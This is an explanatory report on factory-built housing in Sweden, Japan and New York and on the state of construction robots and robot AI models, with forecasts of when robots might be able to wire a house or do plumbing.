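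Potter nevertheless sees little evidence that factories have made Swedish single-family homes cheaper or raised productivity. Sweden publishes an index of builders' input costs and an index of finished home prices. If factories needed fewer and fewer hours per house, home prices should rise more slowly than input costs, unless builders kept the savings as profit. The evidence for savings is somewhat better for apartments, though Potter isn't confident in it. Neither index measures hours, so they can't show whether a Swedish factory-built house takes less labour than an American site-built one.

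Sweden is also a clear case of a building code holding factories back. Until the 1990s, its code limited wooden buildings to two storeys. The code that replaced it sets safety targets and lets builders choose how to meet them. According to Rupnik and colleagues, nearly 20 per cent of multi-storey housing up to ten storeys now has factory-made timber frames.

In 1962, Japan's government set a target of raising the market share of factory-built homes from under 1 per cent to 15 per cent in ten years. It offered public mortgages to buyers of approved designs. In 1971 a Japanese delegation toured the Operation Breakthrough sites, and in 1973 Japan began to certify whole building systems on their performance, so a company could vary its designs without seeking a new approval each time.

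Burnett contrasts a factory-built share of 3 per cent in America with more than 28 per cent in Japan. The Japanese figure appears to be the share of all new homes that used the certification system in 2021, and Rupnik and colleagues report that more than half of the certified homes were not prefabricated. Japan's factory-built share is therefore probably nearer 15 per cent, which is also the figure an article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser gives for homes prefabricated in steel.

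Even if a certified home is no cheaper to build, Japanese buyers who choose one can get lower mortgage rates, tax reductions and a discount on earthquake insurance. Certified homes are also about a third as likely as others to suffer severe damage in an earthquake. Japan's experience is good evidence that simpler approval and financial incentives can help factories win customers, but much weaker evidence that factories save labour.

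### Plumbing in a Brooklyn factory

In New York, contractors in the licensed trades went to court to protect their work from a factory that made parts of B2, a 32-storey apartment tower in Brooklyn. About 60 per cent of the work on the tower took place off site. Factory workers installed much of the gas, water and sprinkler pipe in the apartments before the apartments were trucked to the site.

New York City requires a licensed master plumber to do plumbing work or supervise it directly and continuously, and it has a similar rule for fire sprinkler pipes. In April 2013, the city's Department of Buildings decided that these rules didn't apply to factory assembly. Two trade groups, the Mechanical Contractors Association of New York and the Plumbing Foundation City of New York, sued in July.

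ENR's *DOB Sued for Approval of Offsite Work on Atlantic Yards' Modular Tower* reports that the trade groups said unsupervised factory work broke the code's safety rules. The developer, Forest City Ratner, replied that its factory workers were unionized and that a licensed engineer approved their work. The city said that licensed people still had to install the systems on site, and that the pipes had to meet the code wherever workers assembled them.

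A trial court rejected the suit in December 2013. On May 21, 2015, an appeals court, the Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously agreed in *Mechanical Contrs. Assn. of N.Y. v New York City Dept. of Bldgs*. The judges asked whether the department had a rational basis for saying that joining pipes in a factory isn't plumbing, rather than deciding the question themselves, and found that it did. They added that a module was unlike the examples of a "structure" in the city's code. Courts elsewhere could uphold the opposite reading if a city's officials adopted it.

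The ruling let factory workers without a plumber's licence do a large part of a plumber's job, but the project still went badly. The tower was due to open in summer 2014. That August, the construction company Skanska, which ran the factory with the developer, Forest City, stopped work in a dispute over who should pay for cost overruns, and each company sued the other. Skanska blamed the design, and Forest City blamed Skanska's management. Forest City later restarted the work without Skanska, and tenants moved in late in 2016, more than two years behind schedule. Forest City used conventional construction for the next towers on the site. The licensing dispute can't explain the delay, because the city's decision stayed in force throughout the lawsuit over it.

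### The 2026 housing act

Congress dropped the chassis requirement in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on July 11, 2026. The act changes the definition of a manufactured home from one built "on a permanent chassis" to one built "with or without a permanent chassis".

States have a year from that date to certify that they treat both kinds of home the same. The certification covers financing, title, insurance, manufacture, sale, taxes, transportation and installation, according to a summary of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Regulatory Reform Act of 2026* (2026). North Carolina has already adopted the new federal definition, effective October 1, 2026. Many other states still mention a permanent chassis in their own definitions and will have to amend them. Until a state certifies, its buyers and manufacturers can't benefit from the change, according to Pew Charitable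 Trusts. Pew expects chassis-free homes to cost thousands of dollars less and to make factory-built duplexes and multi-storey buildings easier to build.

The act should help settle the argument between Schmitz and Potter. If Schmitz is right about the chassis, shipments should rise well above 100,000 a year, starting in the states that certify first. Potter also favours dropping the chassis to cut costs, but doubts that this would open many more places to manufactured homes, because towns can still exclude a home for following the federal code instead of the local one. The act also raises the limits on federally insured loans for manufactured homes, so a boom could have more than one cause. If shipments barely rose even with cheaper homes and larger loans, that would be strong evidence against Schmitz's view.

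## What can robots do on building sites now?

In late 2026, task-specific robots mark floors, drill ceilings, finish drywall, place solar panels and dig on active construction sites. People still set up most of these machines and do the work that comes before and after. General-purpose robots, which learn many tasks with one body and one AI model, have improved quickly this year, but mostly in laboratories, factories and homes. No company appears to have publicly shown a robot pulling cable or joining pipe by itself in an ordinary building.

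### Marking floors and drilling ceilings

Layout robots drive over a building's bare floor and draw the design on it at full size, showing where walls, pipes and other parts will go. Architects, structural engineers, plumbers and electricians traditionally marked this out with plans, a tape measure and a chalk line (Fortune, 2024). Rugged Robots' model uses the building's 3D design files to mark lines, columns and the diameters of water pipes.

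Dusty Robotics makes a similar machine. Construction Owners, an industry news site, lists Suffolk, DPR, Webcor and Turner among the large general contractors that have expanded their use of such tools. The robots still need people. Jared Christman, who writes about technology for electrical contractors, advises firms to check the robot's accuracy on a small part of a project first, and to train their layout crews to prepare the files, run the robot and deal with its problems. Somebody also has to get the drawing right, because the robot will mark a switch where the drawing shows it, even if that is a bad place for it.

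Figures on staffing are scarce, and one of the clearer examples comes from road building. According to EC&M's *How Cobots Are Changing Electrical Job Sites* (2025), Emery Sapp & Sons uses a robot to paint a mark every 15 feet where crews will cut joints in the concrete. Previously a surveyor marked every 90 feet, and three people with a long tape filled in the rest. Now one surveyor does the whole job with the robot and makes sure it doesn't get stuck. This is a manager's account of the firm's first season with the robot, not a measured trial.

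Ceiling drilling is closer to the work of the licensed trades, since electricians and pipefitters need hundreds of holes for the hangers that hold up conduit and pipe. For Hilti's Jaibot, a designer adds the depth and diameter of each hole to the building's digital model and uploads the list. On site, an operator logs in, and the robot downloads the list, drills the holes and records where it put them. This spares workers from spending a shift craning their necks or lying on their backs. But the robot depends on an accurate digital model, which a large office building is much more likely to have than a house.

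### Drywall, solar panels and excavators

Drywall finishers cover the joints between panels with wet compound, let it dry and sand it smooth. Canvas, another robot that large contractors use, applies the compound and sands it. Okibo's EG7+ scans the room and builds a 3D model of it, so it doesn't need design files or wall markers. Construction Owners reports that the robot reaches 24 feet and weighs about 800 pounds, and that Okibo claims it can finish roughly 1,000 square feet an hour.

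The contractor PCI reported up to five times its usual productivity when using Okibo's robot to sand to the two smoothest standard finishes, according to Robotics 24/7's *Construction robotics company Okibo helping build Netflix House project*. That figure presumably describes the best job, not the average, and a skilled operator still works alongside the robot. The robot suits large rooms, but at 800 pounds it would be awkward to get up the stairs of a house. Mistakes are also easier to find and fix than in wiring, because anyone can see a rough patch of wall and sand it again.

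Rosendin, a large electrical contractor, uses solar robots alongside a licensed trade. Building a solar farm means lifting panels that weigh about 100 pounds onto long rows of racks. Rosendin and ULC Technologies developed three machines to do the lifting. According to The Robot Report, a trade news site, two carry the panels and one sets them in place. Rosendin told EC&M that a crew of two now installs 350 to 400 panels in an eight-hour shift, three times as many as a crew of three or four working by hand. That is about 4.5 to 6 times as many panels per person.

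The gain applies only to placing the panels, and electricians still wire them. Solar farms also require the same operation thousands of times on open ground, unlike ordinary buildings. More contractors are moving toward using robots. *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects* (Thibault, 2026) reports that MasTec, a large energy contractor, will use robotic attachments from the start-up Gritt across its renewable energy sites.

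Digging robots have gone furthest in working without a person at the controls. Bedrock Robotics fits its equipment to existing excavators, which now dig with nobody in the cab on infrastructure projects for firms including Sundt and Zachry, according to Obando (2026) in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*. On a commercial job in Utah, a wheel loader run by the company Actor scoops up material and fills dump trucks with nobody inside. Until now, the robots that have succeeded on sites have mostly been small machines for repetitive tasks, but Thibault (2026) thinks this is beginning to change, in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*.

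We can infer little about wiring from these heavy machines, even though they look more impressive than a robot that draws lines. An excavator bucket can usually be a few centimetres off without doing harm, but a wire that misses its terminal by a few millimetres is not connected.

Most productivity figures for these machines come from their makers or from contractors who bought them. The contractors have less reason to exaggerate, but they tend to talk about the jobs that went well.

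### How many contractors use robots?

The best-known survey of robot use comes from BuiltWorlds, a Chicago research company that studies construction technology. In 2026, 79 per cent of the contractors surveyed used robots on their sites "to some degree", up from 29 per cent in 2025 (BuiltWorlds, 2026). The share that had only tried them out rose from 12 to 32 per cent.

The 2025 figure conflicts with one the company published that year. BuiltWorlds' *Sentiment Around Construction Robotics Innovation Rises While Implementation Wavers* (2025) reported that use had fallen to 46 per cent, from 65 per cent the year before.

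| Edition of the survey | Share using robots that year | Share it gives for the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 46% | 65% |
| 2026 | 79% | 29% |

Leaving trials out of the 46 per cent gives 34 per cent, not 29, so trials don't explain the gap. The summary page of BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) gives another figure, a rise in use of "nearly 45%". This matches neither the increase from 29 to 79 per cent, which is 172 per cent, nor the increase from 46 to 79, which is 72 per cent.

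The editions may have counted different things, since the 2025 account refers to "robotics or automated machinery", a broader category than jobsite robots. The mix of firms may also have changed, since respondents' revenue in the 2025 edition ranged from $2 million to more than $5 billion. Changes in the number of trials also affect the figures. Audrey Lynch, who wrote the reports, attributed the 2025 fall to fewer firms running trials, while more were using robots repeatedly. Trials increased again in 2026 and account for 20 of the 50 points of reported growth.

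A follow-up, BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), found that no respondent had made robots a standard part of operations. About 16 per cent used them regularly across projects, and another 19 per cent used them selectively. Layout was the most common use, at 45 per cent, followed by scanning to record what crews had built, at 35 per cent. Every other use was at 6 per cent or below, so drilling and drywall finishing are still rare even among these firms.

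Roughly a third of the surveyed firms use robots repeatedly, mainly to measure and record. The sample probably leans towards firms that are interested in technology, and we can learn little from it about the tiny companies that build many American houses. A contractor that marked only one floor with a robot during the year also counts as a user. At this level of use, robots are far from doing a large share of the working hours.

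In the follow-up, 39 per cent of firms gave accuracy as a reason and 32 per cent less manual effort, but only 16 per cent mentioned lower costs. Contractor (2026), a magazine for plumbing and heating firms, suggests that more precise layout could save its readers from redoing work and help them coordinate with other trades. These benefits could be worth more than the hours a robot saves on marking, though the survey did not measure them.

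### What a marking and drilling robot could save

Suppose marking and drilling take 15 per cent of an electrical crew's hours, and robots cut that by four fifths, after counting the time people spend looking after them. Both shares are illustrative. A job that used to take the crew 100 hours would then take 88, because marking and drilling would drop from 15 hours to 3. The crew's output per hour would rise by about 14 per cent (100/88).

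More generally, if a task takes a share *s* of the hours and robots remove a fraction *r* of it, output per hour is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *sr*).

A perfect robot (*r* = 1) would raise the crew's output per hour by 18 per cent, because the other 85 hours remain. To double output per hour, robots would have to remove half of all the hours, which would require them to take on the pulling, connecting and testing.

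A 14 per cent gain would still be large for construction, where productivity has barely improved since the late 1980s. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year takes six or seven years to gain as much. But the crew would achieve this gain only if it could fill the 12 hours saved with other work. With Japan's early building robots, crews often spent the time saved waiting for the next step.

### How one model learns many tasks

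Each machine described so far does one job. A general-purpose robot needs software that can learn many jobs. For this, developers now mostly use a robot foundation model, a single large model that they train on many tasks and then tune for a particular one.

A common kind of AI model for robots takes in pictures and words and puts out movements. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes one called π0.7, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. Its larger part is a version of Google's open Gemma 3 language model with four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A smaller part, with 860 million parameters, generates the movements. The language model has general knowledge from outside robotics, so a robot might recognise an electrical outlet without ever having handled one.

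*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier model from the same company controls a robot. The model receives up to four camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, then plans one second of motion as 50 small movements. The robot carries out perhaps the first 20 and takes new pictures, and the model plans again. Models like this learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, many of which people record by steering robots remotely.

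In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets other companies tune its models after this general training (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A customer records demonstrations of its own task and uploads them. The service tunes a model, and the customer tries it on a robot and uses the failures to decide which demonstrations to record next. The robot maker Almond got its machine to smooth the edges of small parts after four days of this process. Actor, the company with the wheel loader in Utah, also works with Physical Intelligence.

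The model usually runs on remote computers, and some early users had trouble with their network connections. Building sites often have poor connections, so a robot might need to run the model on an onboard computer. Physical Intelligence also warns that robotic construction "requires an entire company", as surgery and warehouse automation do, even starting from a good general model.

There is reasonable evidence that the general training helps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute that covered 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The tuned general model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task. This matters for the building trades because nobody could afford to develop a separate robot for each kind of box, clamp and fitting.

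### Why cable and closed walls are hard

Flexible cable is harder for robots to handle than rigid parts. A drill bit keeps its shape when a robot picks it up, but a cable twists, sags and springs back. The position of its end depends on every bend along its length, so the robot has to keep adjusting its plan as it pulls.

Closed walls cause a different problem. The models rely heavily on cameras, which may show only the robot's own hand inside a wall or a crowded electrical box. The hand also has to fit into these spaces. Electricians fish cable by feel, but many robots have little sense of touch.

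Force matters even when the robot can see well. A loose screw terminal can look exactly like a tight one, and the robot has to turn the screw hard enough to grip the wire without stripping the thread. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door with a key, the roboticist who had set the challenge called it "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing".

A robot also needs transfer to work in a building it has never seen. Transfer is the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in a new place without retraining. Epoch AI says that robots without transfer may be acceptable in some factories and warehouses, but not on building sites, which are unstructured and change constantly.

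### Epoch AI's review of early 2026

Epoch AI reviewed what autonomous robots could do in early 2026, looking at reliability, speed, cost and transfer. It left out robots that follow a fixed script or have a person steering them. It gave each task one of five ratings, from "early research stage" to "production deployment".

| Task | Rating | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable, close to human speed |
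| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a person |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Significant limits in lab | No robot had tried the whole task |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | Often unreliable, with no transfer to new objects |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research stage | The robot held planks while a person drove the screws |

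The computer case is the best stand-in for electrical work. Epoch AI chose it because the space is cramped and the view is poor, as they are in a breaker panel or junction box. Robots had done much better with sockets they could reach easily. In one experiment, a robot plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100 per cent success, but took 27 seconds each time. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed 99 per cent reliability at human speed for humanoid robots that plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. That shows robots can handle a flexible cable, at least on a production line where the same socket comes past each time.

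Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average across a set of hard manual tasks, including using a key. The company collected less than nine hours of training data for most of the tasks, so the figure shows what a general model could do with modest tuning. More data would probably have raised it. That success rate is far too low for an electrician making connections, though an apprentice with only nine hours of practice would not work alone either.

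Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Epoch AI does not regard speed as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. On a building site, though, the longer hours would only partly make up for the slower work. In 20 hours, a robot five times slower than an electrician would do about half of the electrician's eight-hour day's work, and one ten times slower would do a quarter. The drywall crew would have to wait longer unless the contractor used several robots at once.

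The main obstacle was that robots' skills transferred poorly to new tasks and places. In most demonstrations, a robot did a task it had practised, in the place where it had practised. Among manual tasks, the clearest exceptions were folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, which robots had done in homes that were not in their training data. These tasks are an easier test of transfer than working on a breaker panel would be, because a robot that folds a shirt badly can start again.

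### What has improved since

Progress has been fastest in precise work that a robot can practise. In the RL Token experiments, Xu and colleagues tested their method on tasks involving screws, zip ties, a charger and an Ethernet plug. The method leaves the large model unchanged and trains a much smaller network to correct the movements the large model proposes. The small network receives a compressed summary of what the large model perceives (the "RL token") and practises on the real robot while a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Its corrections have to stay close to the original movements, so the robot refines a roughly correct action instead of searching from scratch.

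After a few minutes to a few hours of practice, the robot did the hardest part of a task up to three times faster. On a difficult screw task, its success rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent. On some tasks, it became faster than a person steering it remotely. People work more slowly by remote control than with their own hands, but this means a robot can improve beyond what its teachers demonstrated.

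By October, researchers had applied the same approach to flexible cables. *eRLT* (2026) tested robots on plugging in a USB connector and a motherboard's ribbon cable, with 80 practice runs for the first, 90 for the second, and people stepping in to help. A robot could get that much practice while wiring a new house, where one type of box comes up dozens of times. Such practice would help much less in an old house, where an electrician may see a particular fault only once.

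In June, the Canadian company Sanctuary AI reported a much better result on a narrower task. The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI validates physical AI performance at Tier 1 automotive supplier* (2026) describes a robot that plugs a flexible wire into a part moving along a conveyor. It succeeded more than 99.5 per cent of the time and took 2.54 seconds per attempt, fast enough for the customer's production line. This was a proof of concept on one task, but it is strong evidence that robots can now handle a loose wire when everything around it is predictable.

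If a house has 180 wire connections, an invented but plausible number, and a robot gets each one right 99.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 180 are right is 0.995 to the power of 180, or about 41 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it would be about 84 per cent. The important number is therefore how many bad connections the robot fails to notice, since 99.5 per cent might be enough if it tested each connection and redid the failures. Checking and redoing connections is much easier with connectors that click into place than with screw terminals.

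Robot models have also become better at applying learned skills to new situations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported in April that the new model could do tasks that were not in its training data by recombining skills it had learned elsewhere. It worked with unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no folding data. The company also says the model now matches models tuned for a single task on a wide range of tasks, which would reduce the need for tuning.

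The humanoid maker Figure has since published a larger test. Its Helix 2.5 model, announced in September, completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes it had not seen before, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour managed 9 per cent, which suggests that data on how people move and handle things can replace some of the expensive robot demonstrations. A robot that fails at household chores 44 per cent of the time is still far from one that a contractor would send to a customer's house alone.

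Robots are also getting better with tools. Sina Tech's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes researchers who taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then swapped the brush for a banana. The robot turned the banana sideways, held it against the table and swept with it. Electricians improvise with tools like this fairly often.

Zinova, a San Jose start-up, has aimed more directly at construction. Drills, nail guns and many saws share a pistol grip and a trigger, so its robot holds them with a simple clamp instead of a complicated hand. Sensors measure force, twisting and vibration, which lets the robot respond when a drill bit is about to jam. *Construction Robots Just Took A Giant Leap Forward* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a video in which the robot makes a concrete wall panel from start to finish, tacking wood, drilling, placing steel bars and smoothing the concrete. This is the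 most relevant demonstration so far for the drilling part of an electrician's work, but it is a company video of one small panel, and a clamp that works well on a drill would be little use for folding wires into a box.

### Cable and pipe in real buildings

Some machines already work on cable outside the laboratory, but people make the decisions. EC&M reports that the contractor Tri-City Electric uses remote-controlled cutters in industrial buildings. Workers there sometimes have to remove cables that run beside live ones, and they have come close to accidents by choosing the wrong set. They still have to identify the right cables themselves, but they now set up the cutter and stand back before it cuts, which protects them if they choose wrong.

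ULC Technologies, Rosendin's partner on the solar robots, also developed a cable-splicing machine with the New York utility Con Edison, and The Robot Report gave it an innovation award in 2024. It may be the closest thing to a robot that joins cable in the field. But splicing a utility's cables is different from joining the thin wires in a house, and a utility has many similar joints to make.

The clearest public description of robots pulling cable through a building is a patent filing on USPTO.report. In the proposed system, software works out a route from the digital building plan, and a labourer walks along it, leaving small robots at the right spots. The robots then pull wire through pipes that are already installed. This sensibly avoids the hardest part, since the pipe guides the wire and the labourer deals with stairs and clutter. However, a patent filing doesn't require a working product,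 and most American houses have cable stapled to the studs rather than wire in pipes.

*Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Construction?* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2025) summarises a McKinsey report that lists pulling wire among the early jobs humanoid robots could do. According to the report, humanoids were "not yet a fixture at construction sites" and needed to get better at using small tools, climbing ladders and walking on uneven ground, all of which a crew wiring a house does on an ordinary day.

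There are even fewer examples of robots doing plumbing. Robots inspect the insides of live gas mains, and layout robots mark where pipes will go, but there seems to be no public example of a robot cutting and joining pipe in a building without a person guiding it. The same is true of stripping wires and connecting them to outlets. Some company may have done either privately, but robot makers publish videos of much smaller achievements, and a start-up that could wire even one room of a real house would have strong reason to show it to investors.

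## When might robots be able to do a whole electrical or plumbing job?

Robots will probably be able to wire a new house by about the mid-2030s. In 2023, AI researchers expected this by about 2040. Doing everything an electrician or plumber does, including finding faults in old buildings, will probably take longer. Forecasts differ by decades, partly because small changes in the question change the answer a lot.

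These dates are for feasibility, not for permission or adoption.

### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. The survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. One was to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", given only a one-sentence instruction and the information about the house that a human electrician would have. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do this within 17 years, or by about 2040.

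Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. This is a loose standard, because a robot could qualify even if it took a month to wire each house and cost millions of dollars, and the question did not require the wiring to pass an inspection. The question also covered only new homes, so the answer is a poor guide to when a robot could find out why an outlet in an old house is dead.

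Each researcher saw only four of the tasks, so about 250 people answered the question about wiring. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of success. The others gave the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth rising curve, a cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the chance, according to person *i*, that the task will be feasible within *t* years, the combined forecast from *n* people is

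F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date is the year in which *F(t)* reaches 50 per cent.

Suppose three people put the chance of success within 17 years at 95, 45 and 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so their combined forecast reaches even odds in 17 years. Their individual forecasts might reach even odds after 6, 19 and 60 years, an average of 28. Averaging the chances instead of the dates therefore stops a few people with very distant dates from pushing the result far into the future.

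The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named years gave a 50% chance of this within 17 years, while those who estimated the chances for fixed periods gave a 50% chance within 34. The same pattern appeared across the survey. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the researchers weighted both equally, and the 2040 date for wiring combines the two sets of answers.

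### How good were the researchers' other forecasts?

The researchers expected only three of the 39 tasks to take AI longer than wiring, and all three were intellectual. They expected AI to need 19 years to write a high-quality machine learning paper, 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

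AI had done both mathematical tasks by late 2026, about three years after the survey. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November. The survey's wording ruled out human help, and the AI may have had some, but that could hardly explain a forecasting error of more than twenty years.

Other experts made the same mistake much later. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 per cent a year, and AI did so about a year after they published. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting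 contests, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much.

If AI researchers' forecasts are generally too late, robots should be able to wire a house well before 2040. AI needed about a seventh of the expected time to prove publishable theorems. The simplest correction would be to shrink the 17-year wiring forecast by the same proportion, to about two and a half years, which would have made wiring feasible in early 2026. A lab might have had the ability and not used it, but this is hard to believe when the best published success rates on household chores in unfamiliar homes are still close to 50 per cent.

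The survey also suggests that the researchers misjudged both how fast AI was improving and which tasks were hard. They expected AI to wire a house before it proved publishable theorems, and the opposite happened. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones. Construction wasn't in the top five. The respondents seem to have assumed that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Correcting that mistake gives no reason to expect better robot hands.

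Forecasts of when machines will do physical work have often moved later. Grace and colleagues found that, between the 2016 survey and those of 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, have also pushed back the date when they expect a robot to build with LEGO as well as a kindergartner. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* put it in September 2026. By October 2025, the date listed beside Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) was March 2027.

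AI progress in mathematics was also unusually easy to speed up, because a model can attempt a proof thousands of times and a computer can check the result. A robot's attempts are slow, wear out the machine and may ruin a wall. The failed forecasts are therefore weak direct evidence about manual skill.

AI's progress in mathematics is much more relevant to the reasoning in the job than to the manual work. An electrician also reads drawings, adds up loads, applies the code and works out which joint has probably failed. An AI that can do research mathematics is unlikely to struggle with the reasoning in these tasks, although it still needs a robot to take the readings. If the researchers' 17-year estimate includes time for this part of the work, their date should be earlier. AI's ability to reason could also speed up robotics research.

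### Can robots get enough data?

The strongest case for fast progress is that robots may learn the way language models did. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI and robots could keep a whole industrial economy going without people, a much harder milestone than wiring a house. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

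They disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that robots' "brains" are a bigger obstacle than their bodies, since manufacturers already make thousands of humanoids that nobody can put to much use. She points out that language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, because developers trained them on a broad range of text. She expects manual skills to follow a similar pattern. If so, robots would learn to handle cable along with hundreds of other skills, and nobody would have to develop a robot specifically for electrical work.

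However, language models could learn from the internet, and robots have no comparable source of data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long, or nearly 900 million hours, to read the text that trained a large language model. A developer with 50,000 hours of robot demonstrations would need about 17,500 times as much data to match that, which would take about 14 years if the data doubled every year.

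The comparison is rough because an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of robot movement. Robots may also need much less data, because their models build on language models and can learn partly from data on human behaviour, as Figure's did. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* suggests that humanoids could learn from millions of construction videos, though developers would first have to obtain them. But a video of an electrician tightening a terminal doesn't record how hard they turned the screw.

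Robots could also collect the data as they work. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 73 million hours a year and reach Goldberg's figure in 12 years, while a hundred thousand would take a little over one year. But customers will keep that many robots busy only if the robots are already useful. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for some paid jobs, then learning from the data they gather. Today's layout and drilling robots could do this on building sites, but they don't handle cable.

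Simulation is another inexpensive way for robots to practise. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) concludes that the speed of progress will depend on good training data and on combining large models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Simulators model rigid objects much better than cable, whose movement depends on small differences in stiffness and friction. A robot trained on an inaccurate virtual cable may learn movements that fail on a real one.

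The shortage of data is a good reason to doubt that general-purpose robots will match human workers within two or three years. It is a weaker reason to expect a delay until 2040, because several developers are trying different ways to solve the problem and only one has to succeed.

### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, thinks more data of the present kind won't be enough. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on a very rich sense of touch, and that engineers don't have sensors that could record the signals behind it. Developers therefore can't train robots on those signals, however many videos they collect.

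Collier also gave the usual reply, that a robot needn't sense the world as a person does. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot's hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared ones.

Sensors and cameras could help a robot with some of an electrician's tasks more than others. A robot can measure the force on a terminal screw more exactly than a person can feel it. It could also fish cable through a closed wall with a tiny camera on the end of the tape. Folding stiff wires into a crowded box is harder, because the hand has to respond to many small contacts that no camera can see.

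Lee adds that some abilities of the human body may have no mechanical equivalent for a long time. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. This argument matters less for wiring than for replacing people altogether, because builders of new houses can change the work to suit robots, for example by using connectors that click into place. In an old house, though, the robot has to deal with whatever is already in the wall.

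### The last one per cent

Lee's other main objection is reliability. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving car software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly. People thought they could extrapolate to 99.99 per cent, but it proved very hard to predict when the software would get there. He expects robots to have the same trouble with unusual cases. His example is workers who move through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cables, which is close to what electricians and plumbers do under old houses.

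Demonstrations can hide this problem. The roboticist Nikhil Krishnaswamy told WHYY that in some of the best-known videos, engineers know the setting in advance and carefully plan the robot's actions before filming. Brooks complains that people hear about a new research result and assume it will change everything. Success in homes that a robot has never seen is much better evidence, so Figure's 56 per cent is more informative than a video of a flawless demonstration.

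In the earlier example of a house with 180 wire connections, a robot that gets 99 per cent of them right leaves about two bad ones. At 99.99 per cent, about one house in 56 has a bad connection. A builder would want proof of such a figure. By a standard rule of thumb, it takes about 30,000 connections in a row without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is about 167 houses, which ten robots could wire in four months at a house a week each.

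Wiring new houses is an easier problem for a robot than driving, because dangerous situations on the road are rare and varied, and a car can't stop for an hour to check its work. A robot electrician can test every connection with the power off. Work in old houses is more like driving, because the same fault seldom comes up twice.

Cotra expects general ability to cover the unusual cases. She thinks that within ten years AI systems will be much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by reading about them and improving through trial and error. That would work for fitting an awkward pipe bracket, but trial and error is dangerous with gas leaks, so a robot would need to recognise the limits of its ability and call a person.

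Lee also notes that a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory, and that a prototype may run for only an hour or two on a battery. These problems mostly affect cost. A lab could replace a robot's motors every week and still show that it can wire a house, but no contractor would buy that robot.

### AI that does robotics research

Progress could also be fast because AI may help improve robots. AI can already write software and analyse experiments, and it could design better robot hands, build more accurate simulators and choose which demonstrations to collect. Cotra's ten-year forecast relies partly on big increases in general AI ability.

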